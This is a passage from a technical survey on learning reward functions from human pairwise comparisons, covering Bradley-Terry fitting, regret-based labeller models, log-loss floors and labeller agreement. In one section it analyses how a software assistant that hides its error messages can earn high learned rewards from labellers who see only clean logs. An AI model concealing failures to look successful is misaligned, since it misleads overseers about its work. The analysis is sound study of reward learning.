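*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) lists the squared, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses as common members of the family. The plain hinge loss, max(0, 1 − v), isn't one of them. If one item in a pair wins with probability p above one half, the expected hinge loss for that pair is lowest at v = 1, so probabilities of 0.731 and 0.9933 give the same gap. The expected squared loss, based on (v − 1)², is lowest at v = 2p − 1, which gives gaps of 0.46 and 0.99. Raheja and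 Pochhi list methods that use each of these losses to train language models on comparisons, so changing the method can also change the decoder.

Random answers are a harder case. Reid and Williamson prove that no convex proper loss is robust to misclassification noise. (A convex loss has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck.) Switching from the log-loss to another convex proper loss is therefore no substitute for modelling random answers, or lapses. If the learner keeps the log-loss but adds a 1% lapse rate to the response model, a single surprising answer can add at most 5.3 to the loss, however large the estimated gap. Without lapses in the model, a surprising answer at a gap of 20 adds 20. However, adding the lapse rate makes the loss non-convex.

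### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

So far the labeller has compared the rewards of finished outcomes. In longer tasks, people often compare short fragments of behaviour, and it is less obvious what they are judging. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each fragment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return achievable from state s. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, the regret of a fragment is

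regret = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V*(last state)].

The preference probability is still a sigmoid, but its input is now the difference in regret.

In one of their examples, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent takes two steps towards the goal in the first fragment and two steps away in the second. Both fragments' rewards sum to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first fragment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the agent spent two steps moving away and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first fragment 98% of the time.

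The two models can predict opposite answers. In the drinks task, the plastic cup earns 6 immediately, while walking to the cupboard earns nothing at first but leads to the best return, 9. A labeller who compares the rewards of these two first steps prefers the plastic cup with probability 0.9975. A labeller who compares their regrets, 3 for the cup and 0 for walking, prefers walking with probability 0.953.

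*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about what happens when the labeller judges regret but the learner's decoder assumes summed reward. An action's optimal advantage is the negative of its regret, and the learner mistakes this advantage for the reward. In the drinks task, the learned rewards would be −3 for the cup, 0 for walking, 0 for fetching the glass and −10 for breaking it, plus an unknown constant for each step.

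Without the constant, this mistake is harmless, because the rewards are a shaped version of the true ones, with V* as the potential, and fetching the glass is still the best plan. But comparisons between single steps don't determine the constant, which matters because the routes differ in length. If the constant is −5, the return is −8 for the plastic cup and −9.5 for fetching the glass, so the robot hands over the cup.

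Knox and colleagues show that the constant is also a problem when the labeller does add up rewards. They compare only fragments of equal length, so adding the same number to every step changes no answer. In the example with the goal, the answers are the same whether each step has a reward of −1 or +1, although a reward of +1 would lead an agent to avoid the goal forever. Comparing fragments of different lengths, as Skalse and colleagues do with the empty fragment, would remove this ambiguity.

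They then prove that, with unlimited answers, a regret-based decoder identifies a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the labeller never errs. A fragment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the top-ranked fragments reveal every optimal action.

Noiseless comparisons of summed reward carry no such guarantee. One counterexample from Knox and colleagues has the same form as the earlier choice between B and a gamble on A or C. A safe action gives 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The safe action is better if the prize is 9, and the risky one is better if it is 11, but error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases. A second counterexample involves no chance. A shortcut ends a task in one step with a reward of −10, and a detour ends it in two steps. The detour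 is better if each of its steps gives −4 and worse if each gives −6, but the labeller prefers a single detour step to the shortcut in both cases.

With a prize of 11, the regret labeller prefers taking the risk and losing 10 to playing safe and getting 0, because taking the risk was the right decision. Someone can only answer like this if they already know the odds and the size of the prize and have worked out which action is better, and that knowledge is the source of the extra information in their answers. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. The theorem also guarantees only that the best policies are recovered, which is the weakest grade of recovery. For example, noiseless regret answers would be the same for a prize of 11 and a prize of 1,000.

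Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to test whether people actually answer this way. A van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid small amounts for the roads it used. The subjects first learned these rewards, expressed in dollars, and then compared pairs of three-step fragments. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 subjects.

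| Model of the answers | Log-loss on held-out answers |
| --- | --- |
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's log-loss of 0.57 is equivalent to always giving the observed answer a probability of about 0.57, and the equivalent probability for summed reward is 0.54. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because subjects could also answer "same", and no model of this kind can have a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

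The choice of model affected the final driving mainly when data were scarce. With roughly 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the data solely to help the summed-reward model, which otherwise did worse than random driving, so the comparison wasn't biased against it. However, the comparison covered only one task, and the subjects had just learned the true rewards.

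The choice between regret and summed reward doesn't affect chatbots that write a single reply, because the difference in regret between two fragments equals the difference in summed reward when both start in the same state, have deterministic transitions and end the task.

### Answers based on what the labeller saw

A labeller can also judge the right quantity from incomplete evidence. As Lang and colleagues showed with the software assistant that hides its error messages, the standard decoder then recovers returns as the labeller imagined them. They also ask whether a better decoder could undo the damage. In their model, the labeller sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected returns under that belief:

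P(o beats o′) = σ(β[expected return given o − expected return given o′]).

Suppose a successful installation has a return of 5, an openly reported failure 0 and a hidden failure −1. Success and hidden failure both produce a clean log, while an openly reported failure produces an error log. A labeller who sees a clean log thinks success is 80% likely and a hidden failure 20% likely, so the expected return is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8. With β = 1, the labeller prefers the clean log to the error log with probability 0.978. The standard decoder assigns a return of 3.8 to everything that produces a clean log, including hidden failures.

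A decoder that takes the 80% belief into account has one equation for two unknowns, so it can't distinguish returns of 5 and −1 from returns of 4 and 3. Both pairs average 3.8, but under the second, hiding an error would be better than reporting it. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that the answers determine the returns up to a constant and a set of changes called the ambiguity. The ambiguity disappears in some environments, but in others it is large enough for the learned policy to be arbitrarily bad.

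A second kind of evidence can remove this ambiguity. If the labeller also sees a shorter log that leaves success and hidden failure equally likely, the expected return for that log is 2, and the two equations together give returns of 5 for success and −1 for hidden failure. But this works only if the learner knows the labeller's beliefs. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner can't infer both a person's values and their way of choosing from behaviour without further assumptions. Their proof-of-concept experiments show that modelling what the labeller sees can improve the result.

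### Labellers who disagree

Most datasets pool the answers of many people, so the answers can look random even if each person's answer is deterministic. This happens in the derivation of the logistic model from labellers' errors, where the pooled answers vary because different people have different errors. If 73.1% of people would always choose B over A and the rest would always choose A, the logistic decoder gives a reward gap of 1. That gap measures how widely people agree that B is better, which may have little to do with how much better any of them think it is. Asking the same person the same question again would help to show whether the randomness comes from individuals' answers or from differences between people.

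Pooling people's answers can even reverse the sign of the average reward gap. Suppose nine people in ten think reply X is better than reply Y by 1, one in ten thinks it is worse by 20, and the two groups' rewards share a common scale. The average gap is −1.1. But the pooled probability that X wins is 0.658, because a person with a very strong objection can only vote against X every time. The logistic decoder turns this probability into a gap of +0.65.

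Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) analyse the general problem, which Lang and colleagues summarise as learning without relevant information, such as the identity of the person who answered. More pairwise comparisons won't supply that information. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers from a mixed population can't identify the types of people in it, and that rankings of three or more items are necessary. For example, half of one population might rank three items A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while half of a second population ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, but B is nobody's first choice in the first population and is the first choice of half the people in the second.

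A single person can also have conflicting objectives, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car. If forced to choose between a fast, risky trip and a slow, safe one, they may pick each equally often, just as they would with two identical trips. Drago and colleagues therefore let the labeller also answer "equivalent" or "incomparable", and fit a separate reward for each objective. In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the reward gap between the two options varies more across objectives. For example, if one trip is ahead by 4 on speed and behind by 4 on safety, the probability of "incomparable" is 98% with moderate values for the model's other parameters, compared with 17% for two identical trips.

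The extra answer makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no response model that behaves sensibly for very large and very small gaps has a convex log-loss. Their method also requires the designer to know the number of objectives in advance.

### Bradley-Terry models and classifiers compared

A learner that only needs to rank replies may not need a model of comparisons. Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this idea by comparing Bradley-Terry reward models with ordinary classifiers in more than 12,000 runs. To train a classifier, they split each comparison into two separate examples, the reply that won and the reply that lost. The classifier learns to predict whether a reply wins, and the log-odds of its prediction serve as the reward.

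A classifier that treats the items separately is a different decoder, because it measures how often an item beats its usual opponents. If all pairs of A, B and C are equally common, it gives gaps of 1.3 and 5.9 instead of 1 and 5. The result also depends on how often each pair is compared. If there are 81 comparisons of C with B for every 9 of B with A and 1 of C with A, B wins 8% of its comparisons and A wins 24%, so the classifier ranks A above B. Bradley-Terry fitting keeps the right order because it accounts for the opponent's strength.

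The experiments used the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without additional fine-tuning. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing "golden" reward models stood in for human labellers, with errors that followed the logistic curve. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. To score a learned reward, the researchers used it to pick the best of 500 replies to each prompt, then checked that reply's golden reward.

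The classifiers did better overall, and their results fell less as the error rate rose. They also stayed ahead as the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000, with β fixed at 1. But Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, which is the relevant case for a learner with near-deterministic answers.

It is less clear how far the finding carries over. Picking the best of 500 replies tests only whether the top of the ranking is right, so a reward function that badly distorts the gaps between replies could still get a perfect score. The simulated labellers also made exactly the kind of errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, with no lapses, hidden information or disagreement, so the experiments can't show which method would handle those problems better.

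Sun and colleagues also found that comparing replies to different prompts improved the learned rewards, especially when the two replies to a single prompt were similar in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the longer version of the same work, explains that replies to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, so labellers make fewer mistakes about which is better. In a calculation with normally distributed rewards, the share of correct labels rises from 67% to 84% when the variance of the rewards increases tenfold. More correct labels help recover the order of the rewards, but the paper's error bound favours comparing replies that are close in reward for estimating the size of the gaps between them.

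## Reading the log-loss against the conditional entropy of the answers

Log-loss is the easiest number to report once a learner has chosen a decoder and fitted a reward, but it means little on its own. On a dataset with only comparisons of B with A, a learner with exactly the right rewards has an expected log-loss of 0.58. On a dataset with only comparisons of C with B, a learner that estimates the reward gap as 3 when it is 5 has an expected log-loss of 0.07. The second learner has the lower loss despite its less accurate reward because the answers it had to predict were much less random.

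### Splitting the loss into two parts

Take a question whose answer is 1 with true probability q, and suppose the model gives that answer probability p. The expected log-loss on the question is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Adding and subtracting q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) turns this into

[−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)] + [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The first bracket is the entropy of the answer and doesn't involve the model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the modelled probabilities, KL(q‖p). It can't be negative. Because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

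−KL(q‖p) = q log(p/q) + (1 − q) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + (q − p) = 0,

and the two sides are equal only if p = q. Averaging over all the questions gives

expected log-loss = H(Y | X) + E[KL(q‖p)].

The expected log-loss cannot fall below the conditional entropy H(Y | X), and any excess over it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

Pukdee and colleagues prove this for comparisons stored as triplets that list the winner first. The same pair of replies can therefore appear in two forms, which the proof groups together before splitting the loss. Each pair's weight is then the share of all comparisons that involve it, whichever reply wins.

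### The floor for A, B and C

Log-loss is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Some papers use bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. The table gives the floor for each pair and the extra loss from getting the gap wrong by 1. The last column shows how many answers it takes, on average, to make the true gap 20 times as likely as the overstated one.

| Pair | True gap | Floor | Extra loss if the gap is 1 too small | Extra loss if the gap is 1 too large | Answers needed |
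| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B and A | 1 | 0.582 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 36 |
| C and B | 5 | 0.040 | 0.0047 | 0.0025 | about 1,220 |
| C and A | 6 | 0.017 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | about 3,300 |

Overstating the gap adds about 34 times as much log-loss for B and A as for C and B. For a small error d in the gap, the extra loss is roughly p(1 − p)d²/2, where p(1 − p) is 0.197 for B and A and 0.0066 for C and B.

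In a dataset with equal numbers of all three comparisons, the floor on the expected log-loss is 0.2132. A learner that reports rewards of 0, 1 and 7 has an expected log-loss of 0.2143, so its fit looks perfect when both figures are rounded to 0.21. Reporting 0, 2 and 6 instead gives 0.242.

Sampling noise can easily hide differences this small. Each answer about C and B adds either 0.007 or 5.007 to the loss of a learner with the correct gap, so the average over 1,000 held-out answers has a standard error of 0.013. That is five times the increase in expected loss from overstating the gap by 1. Scoring two candidate gaps, 5 and 6, on the same 1,000 answers reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.0026, which is still about as large as the difference.

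Scoring two models on the same answers also lets us compare them without knowing the conditional entropy, which is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one log-loss from the other. In the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used, the regret model's probabilities were closer to the true ones than the summed-reward model's by an estimated 0.05 nats per answer, although nobody knows the conditional entropy of those subjects' answers or how close either model's log-loss came to it.

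### What a loss at the floor leaves open

When the log-loss equals the floor, the model's probabilities are right on the questions in the data. But rare questions have little effect on the average loss. If C and B make up one comparison in a thousand, a model that assigns each answer a probability of one half for that pair raises the average loss by only 0.0007.

Correct probabilities don't single out one reward, because all compatible rewards have the same log-loss.

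Nor does a loss at the floor confirm the decoder. If the data contain only comparisons of B with A and C with B, the logistic and normal-curve models both reach the floor. A much wider range of rewards can fit if attention varies, as Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. In Xing's model, the log-odds of an answer are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward gap that the labeller would find after careful thought, β is how strongly the labeller's attention transmits that gap, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for long replies. If η and β can differ from pair to pair, every set of rewards fits every set of answer probabilities between 0 and 1, because η can absorb whatever the gap leaves unexplained. Setting η to zero still allows any rewards that put each pair in the order the majority chose. A real labeller's attention is unlikely to vary that freely, but any limit on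 it has to come from outside the comparisons.

The floor also covers only the questions that someone asked. An item D that appears in no comparison could have any reward. A neural network will still assign D a reward by extrapolating from the items it was trained on, and the loss on the existing data doesn't test that extrapolation.

### When a Bradley-Terry reward can produce the answers

The floor is reachable only if some reward produces the true answer probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. For a context x and replies y and y′, it is

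ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)],

where P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a row of the dataset has context x, winner y and loser y′. If B is the winner in 731 of 1,000 rows about A and B, the estimate for that pair is 0.731.

They prove that a Bradley-Terry model can represent this distribution if and only if each reply has a positive number h(x, y) such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

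for every compared pair. The reward is then log h. In the running example, h is 1 for A, 2.72 for B and 403 for C. The odds of C beating A, 403 to 1, are the product of 148 to 1 for C against B and 2.72 to 1 for B against A. If C beat A only 99% of the time, the odds would be 99 to 1 and no reward could fit all three pairs.

Xing gives the same condition as a sum, in which the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons must add up to zero. Here the log-odds of B over A, C over B and A over C are 1, 5 and −6, which meet the condition. Answers that never vary fail it because their odds are infinite. The log-loss can then approach its floor of zero, but no finite reward reaches that floor.

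One way of building a dataset guarantees that the condition holds. If the winner comes from one distribution, p₊, and the loser from another, p₋, independently of each other given the prompt, then a Bradley-Terry model fits with

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) ).

Suppose the losing replies are A, B and C equally often, and the winning replies are A 0.25% of the time, B 0.67% and C 99.1%. The log-ratio of winning to losing frequency then rises by 1 from A to B and by 5 from B to C, so training recovers rewards of 0, 1 and 6, up to a constant, even though nobody has judged any of the replies. A developer who pairs a strong model's replies with a weak model's and always marks the strong model's as the winner could reach the lowest possible log-loss with a reward that measures only which model probably wrote a reply.

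Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between winner and loser as a warning sign. Such dependence arises, for example, when someone creates the winning reply by editing the losing one. It is only a warning because their theorem allows a Bradley-Terry model to fit the answer probabilities of dependent data. They also acknowledge that testing for independence may be difficult with high-dimensional data.

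### What fitting recovers when no reward matches

Training returns a reward function even if none can match the true answer probabilities. By the decomposition, it returns the one whose answer probabilities have the smallest average divergence from the true ones, which Pukdee and colleagues describe as a projection onto the Bradley-Terry family. In this case, the lowest loss that training can reach is above the conditional entropy.

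The projection can put items in the wrong order. Xing constructs an example with three items, here X, Y and Z, whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers easily notice that Y is better than Z, but X's advantages are hard to see. Suppose the log-odds are 0.4 for X over Y, 0.4 for X over Z and 2 for Y over Z, with each pair equally common.

| Comparison | True chance that the first item wins | Fitted chance |
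| --- | --- | --- |
| X or Y | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| X or Z | 0.599 | 0.728 |
| Y or Z | 0.881 | 0.752 |

The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted rewards are 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. Y's reward is higher than X's because Y beats Z so often. The best Bradley-Terry loss is 0.612, which reveals a problem only when compared with the floor of 0.571, the conditional entropy of the answers.

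In other cases the fitted reward is unaffected even though the probabilities are wrong. The slope of the expected loss with respect to an item's reward is the sum, over its opponents, of the fitted minus the true chance of winning, weighted by how common each pair is. Errors that cancel in this sum don't change the fitted reward. For example, if every pair among A, B and C is equally common, raising B's true chance of beating A, C's of beating B and A's of beating C by 0.002 each leaves the best-fitting rewards at exactly 0, 1 and 6, but lowers the true log-odds of C beating A from 6 to 5.4.

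Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They created 16 items and used a small neural network to define true rewards between −1 and 1. One set of answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For the other, they shifted the probabilities around cycles of three items, balancing the shifts so that the best-fitting reward stayed the same. They then trained reward models on samples of increasing size.

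| Training comparisons | Reward error, Bradley-Terry answers | Reward error, shifted answers | Probability error, Bradley-Terry answers | Probability error, shifted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward errors are root-mean-square errors, and the probability errors are average absolute errors per pair. With the shifted answers, the reward kept approaching its target, while the probability error levelled off at several percentage points. A reward that converges as the data grow is therefore poor evidence that the Bradley-Terry model is right. The experiment is artificial in that the researchers chose shifts that would leave the reward unchanged, whereas real departures from the model may change it.

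Xing looked for such departures in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic part of the log-odds, which no reward can represent, made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. In 2,000 simulations of voters who followed a fitted Bradley-Terry model, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% from sampling noise alone and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

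The votes therefore probably don't come from any single set of rewards, but assuming that they do adds very little log-loss. The best Bradley-Terry fit has an excess log-loss of 0.0024 nats per vote, or 0.0009 after a rough correction for sampling noise. For comparison, overstating the gap between C and B by 1 adds 0.0025 nats. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence against a single set of rewards to p = 0.06. Xing also points out that pooling votes across prompts and people could create cycles without any failure of attention.

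### Why entropy does not measure information about the gap

It is tempting to read a low floor as a sign of good data, because the labellers are so consistent. What matters for recovering the gap, however, is how much the answer would change if the gap were different. The standard measure is the mutual information between the gap Δ and the answer Y,

I(Δ; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Δ),

the average drop in uncertainty about the answer from learning the gap. It also equals the average drop in uncertainty about the gap from learning the answer.

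Suppose the gap between C and B is equally likely to be 5 or 8. One answer then has an entropy of 0.023 nats and gives 0.0018 nats of information about which gap is right. If the gap between B and A is equally likely to be 1 or 4, one answer gives 0.075 nats, about 42 times as much. An answer can't give more information than its entropy, so an answer that is nearly certain in advance can't reveal much.

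High entropy doesn't guarantee information either. If β and η are both zero in Xing's model, the labeller picks at random. The answer's entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats, the highest possible for a yes-or-no answer, and its information about the gap is zero. For small β, Xing proves that

I(Δ; Y) ≈ ½ σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) β² Var(Δ),

so halving the labeller's attention cuts the information to a quarter.

An even split between two replies can therefore mean that they are about equally good or that the difference is hard to notice. Xing's example of the second case is a fluent but subtly misleading reply. The logistic decoder with a fixed β gives a gap of zero in both cases.

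In a 2017 experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the size of the difference, so it is possible to measure how much information the responses carry about it. In Xing's analysis, one answer carried 0.33 bits (0.23 nats) about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, and its average fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

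The figure of 0.0001 bits overstates the problem for reward learning. The closer bar was equally likely to be on either side, so a learner could learn almost nothing about the size of the difference from a single choice of left or right, whatever the response model. It could learn more from many answers to the same question if it knew β, but the slope of the response curve varied sixfold between people, from 0.45 to 2.70.

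### Estimating the floor from repeated answers

The true probabilities are usually unknown, so the learner has to estimate the conditional entropy. The direct way is to ask the same question several times and insert the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. This estimate is too low on average, because a few answers often agree by chance. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the usual approximation to this bias, which is about 1/(2n) nats for n yes-or-no answers.

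With three answers per question, the average entropy estimate is 0.375 instead of 0.582 for B and A, and 0.013 instead of 0.040 for C and B. Adding 1/(2n), or 0.167, helps for the first pair but would raise the second estimate to 0.18, more than four times the correct value. This approximation is reliable only with enough answers for the rare one to appear. Even in 100 comparisons of C with B, B has a 51% chance of winning none of them, which would make the estimated floor on the log-loss zero.

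Rates of disagreement avoid part of this problem. Two independent answers to the same question differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so the share of questions on which two answers differ is an unbiased estimate of the average even with only two answers each. If that share is d, the floor lies between

2d log 2 and the entropy of an answer with probability (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2.

The floor equals the lower value if every question is either certain or a coin flip, and the upper value if all questions are equally uncertain. When the three comparisons among A, B and C appear equally often, d is 0.137, the range is 0.190 to 0.264, and the true floor is 0.213.

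The conclusion can depend on the choice of estimator. Inoshita studied a program that classifies the emotion in short texts, using a dataset with about 3.4 labels per text. Estimates of the share of the program's errors that no program could have avoided ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. A share above 100% would mean that the program did better than the best possible one. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

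Two of those checks apply directly to rewards. Inoshita estimates the floor from half of the labellers and scores the program on the other half, because using the same labels for both would fit the floor to their noise. A result that beats the floor by more than sampling error is a warning that the floor may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the two numbers may measure different things.

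Inoshita also stresses that the floor is specific to a group of labellers and their instructions. If the answers about B and A vary only because labellers disagree with each other, the floor is 0.582 for a model that isn't given the labeller's identity and zero for one that is.

### How often labellers agree

Recent agreement rates suggest that the log-loss floor is usually well above zero when people compare chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to their own earlier ChatGPT queries, where one reply drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their first answers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) provides a contrasting case, in which people chose which of two captions better matched its image.

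| Answers compared | Agreement | Implied floor, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same person after three days, all comparisons | 68.0% | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| Same person, first answer "slightly better" | 58.6% | 0.57 to 0.60 |
| Same person, first answer "much better" | 73.9% | 0.36 to 0.43 |
| Different people, image captions | 95% | 0.07 to 0.12 |

The ranges come from the formulas above and are rough. On the second occasion, participants could answer "about the same" instead of yes or no, and with 75 comparisons the overall rate has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points. Answers about the captions were nearly deterministic partly because many of the pairs differed greatly in quality, as the paper notes, so the 95% depends on the choice of pairs as much as on the participants' consistency.

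A model can predict noisy answers more accurately than two such answers agree with each other. If each answer matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time, two answers agree 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts the usual preference is right 80% of the time. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" answers. This is close to the 73.9% agreement rate, but the best possible accuracy could be as high as 85%.

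The answers also depend on who gives them. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts on a scale that allowed ties. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These were the easier items, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum. More answers from one group would bring a learner closer to that group's probabilities but would not reduce the difference between the groups.

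In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators ranking research reports agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their differences. The second figure can't be used to estimate the log-loss floor, because the answers are no longer independent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), all five annotators agreed on 42.4% of image comparisons, with a tie allowed as a third answer.

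AI judges agree with people more often when the items being compared are further apart in quality. The automated judge in *ReFigBench* (2026), which scores reconstructed scientific figures, matched 72.4% of decisive human choices overall. The rate was 46.7% when the judge's two scores differed by less than two points and 87.0% when they differed by more than ten. Jha found no such trend between experts and crowdworkers. They disagreed about as often when the two chatbots were close in average quality as when they were far apart. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the difference in average quality between two chatbots is a crude measure of the gap between two particular replies.

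High raw agreement can also come from labels that rarely vary. Four AI judges in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) agreed on 84.3% of labels for whether the sources supported a legal answer. But 86% of the answers received the label "fully supported", so judges who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree at least 74% of the time.

For an AI judge, the log-loss floor depends on what counts as the same question. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its answers have zero conditional entropy given the exact prompt. But the three AI judges that Jha tested reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of items when the two replies swapped places. When only the required output format changed, one judge gave the same answer on 47.2% of items. A learner that always shows the replies in one order and one format could measure a floor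 near zero and fit the answers almost perfectly, even though the reward it recovers partly reflects which reply came first.

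## Fitting a reward when the answers almost never vary

A log-loss floor near zero also causes trouble during fitting. Suppose a labeller compares C with B twenty times and picks C every time. If the reward gap is g, the average log-loss on these answers is

L(g) = log(1 + e^(−g)).

The loss per answer is 0.0067 at a gap of 5, 0.0003 at a gap of 8 and about 0.000000002 at a gap of 20. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. If the fitted gap is 5, something other than the twenty answers determined that value, such as a penalty, a limit on the rewards or the moment when training stopped.

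### How much unanimous answers prove

Twenty identical answers rule out small gaps. If the minority answer has probability q, the chance of never seeing it in n answers is (1 − q)^n. For n = 20, this chance falls below 5% once q exceeds 0.139. At 95% confidence, C therefore wins with probability at least 0.861, which means a gap of at least 1.8 under the logistic decoder. The same reasoning gives no upper limit, because a larger gap always makes twenty identical answers more likely.

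| Identical answers | Minority answer's probability is at most | Gap is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | −2.9 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 5.8 |

At this confidence level, it takes five unanimous answers to establish which item is better. After that, each extra unit of gap requires about 2.7 times as many answers. Showing that the gap is above 5 takes about 446, and showing that it is above 8 takes about 8,900. Allowing for a 1% lapse rate raises the bound for twenty answers only from 1.82 to 1.85.

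Minimising the average log-loss does not account for the amount of evidence. When all the answers agree, the formula for L(g) is the same for one answer as for a thousand, so the fitted gap tends to infinity in both cases.

### When a finite estimate exists

With more than two items, the fit can break down even if some of the answers vary. In 1957, Ford gave the exact condition under which the Bradley-Terry log-loss has a minimum at finite rewards, which are then unique up to a constant. A chain of wins must lead from every item to every other, where each item in the chain has beaten the next at least once. *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models* (2025) extends the analysis to models in which the labeller has more than two possible answers.

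In the earlier example with 100 comparisons per pair, A almost certainly beats B at least once, but C has a 40% chance of winning all 200 of its comparisons. If it does, no chain of wins leads from A or B to C, so C's lead has no finite estimate, though the fitted gap between B and A is still close to 1. If C instead loses to B once, its fitted lead over B is 4.9, and if it loses twice, the lead is 4.2.

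Most reward models don't give each item its own free parameter. They compute the reward from features of the item, and in the simplest case r(i) = w · x(i), where x(i) is a list of features and w a list of weights. Fitting w is then logistic regression on the difference between the winner's features and the loser's. Albert and Anderson worked out in 1984 when logistic regression has finite estimates. SAS's *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, part of the documentation for the company's statistical software, lists the three possible patterns:

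- *Complete separation.* Some choice of weights puts every answer on the correct side. No finite estimate exists.
- *Quasi-complete separation.* Some choice of weights puts no answer on the wrong side but leaves at least one on the boundary. No finite estimate exists here either. The unbeaten C is an example, since a reward of 1 for C and 0 for both A and B gets C's comparisons right and leaves A and B tied.
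- *Overlap.* Neither of the above holds, and finite estimates exist.

Separation is weak evidence that the labellers were consistent. With at least as many weights as comparisons, some choice of weights can usually fit every answer, even if the labellers answered at random. This is especially easy with language-model datasets, because they seldom repeat a pair and answers about different pairs can't directly contradict each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, far more than the N/2 in such a dataset. The paper's theorem about neural reward models caps how much any one answer can add to the measured error, because the uncapped error can be infinite.

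### Where gradient descent goes when there is no minimum

In practice, training stops and returns finite rewards. Reward models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the learner treats the gap between C and B as a single adjustable number, starts it at 0 and takes steps of size 1 on the average loss, the gap is 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. This growth is logarithmic in the number of steps, and it is the same whether the learner has twenty answers or a thousand.

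Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general version. On completely separated data, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

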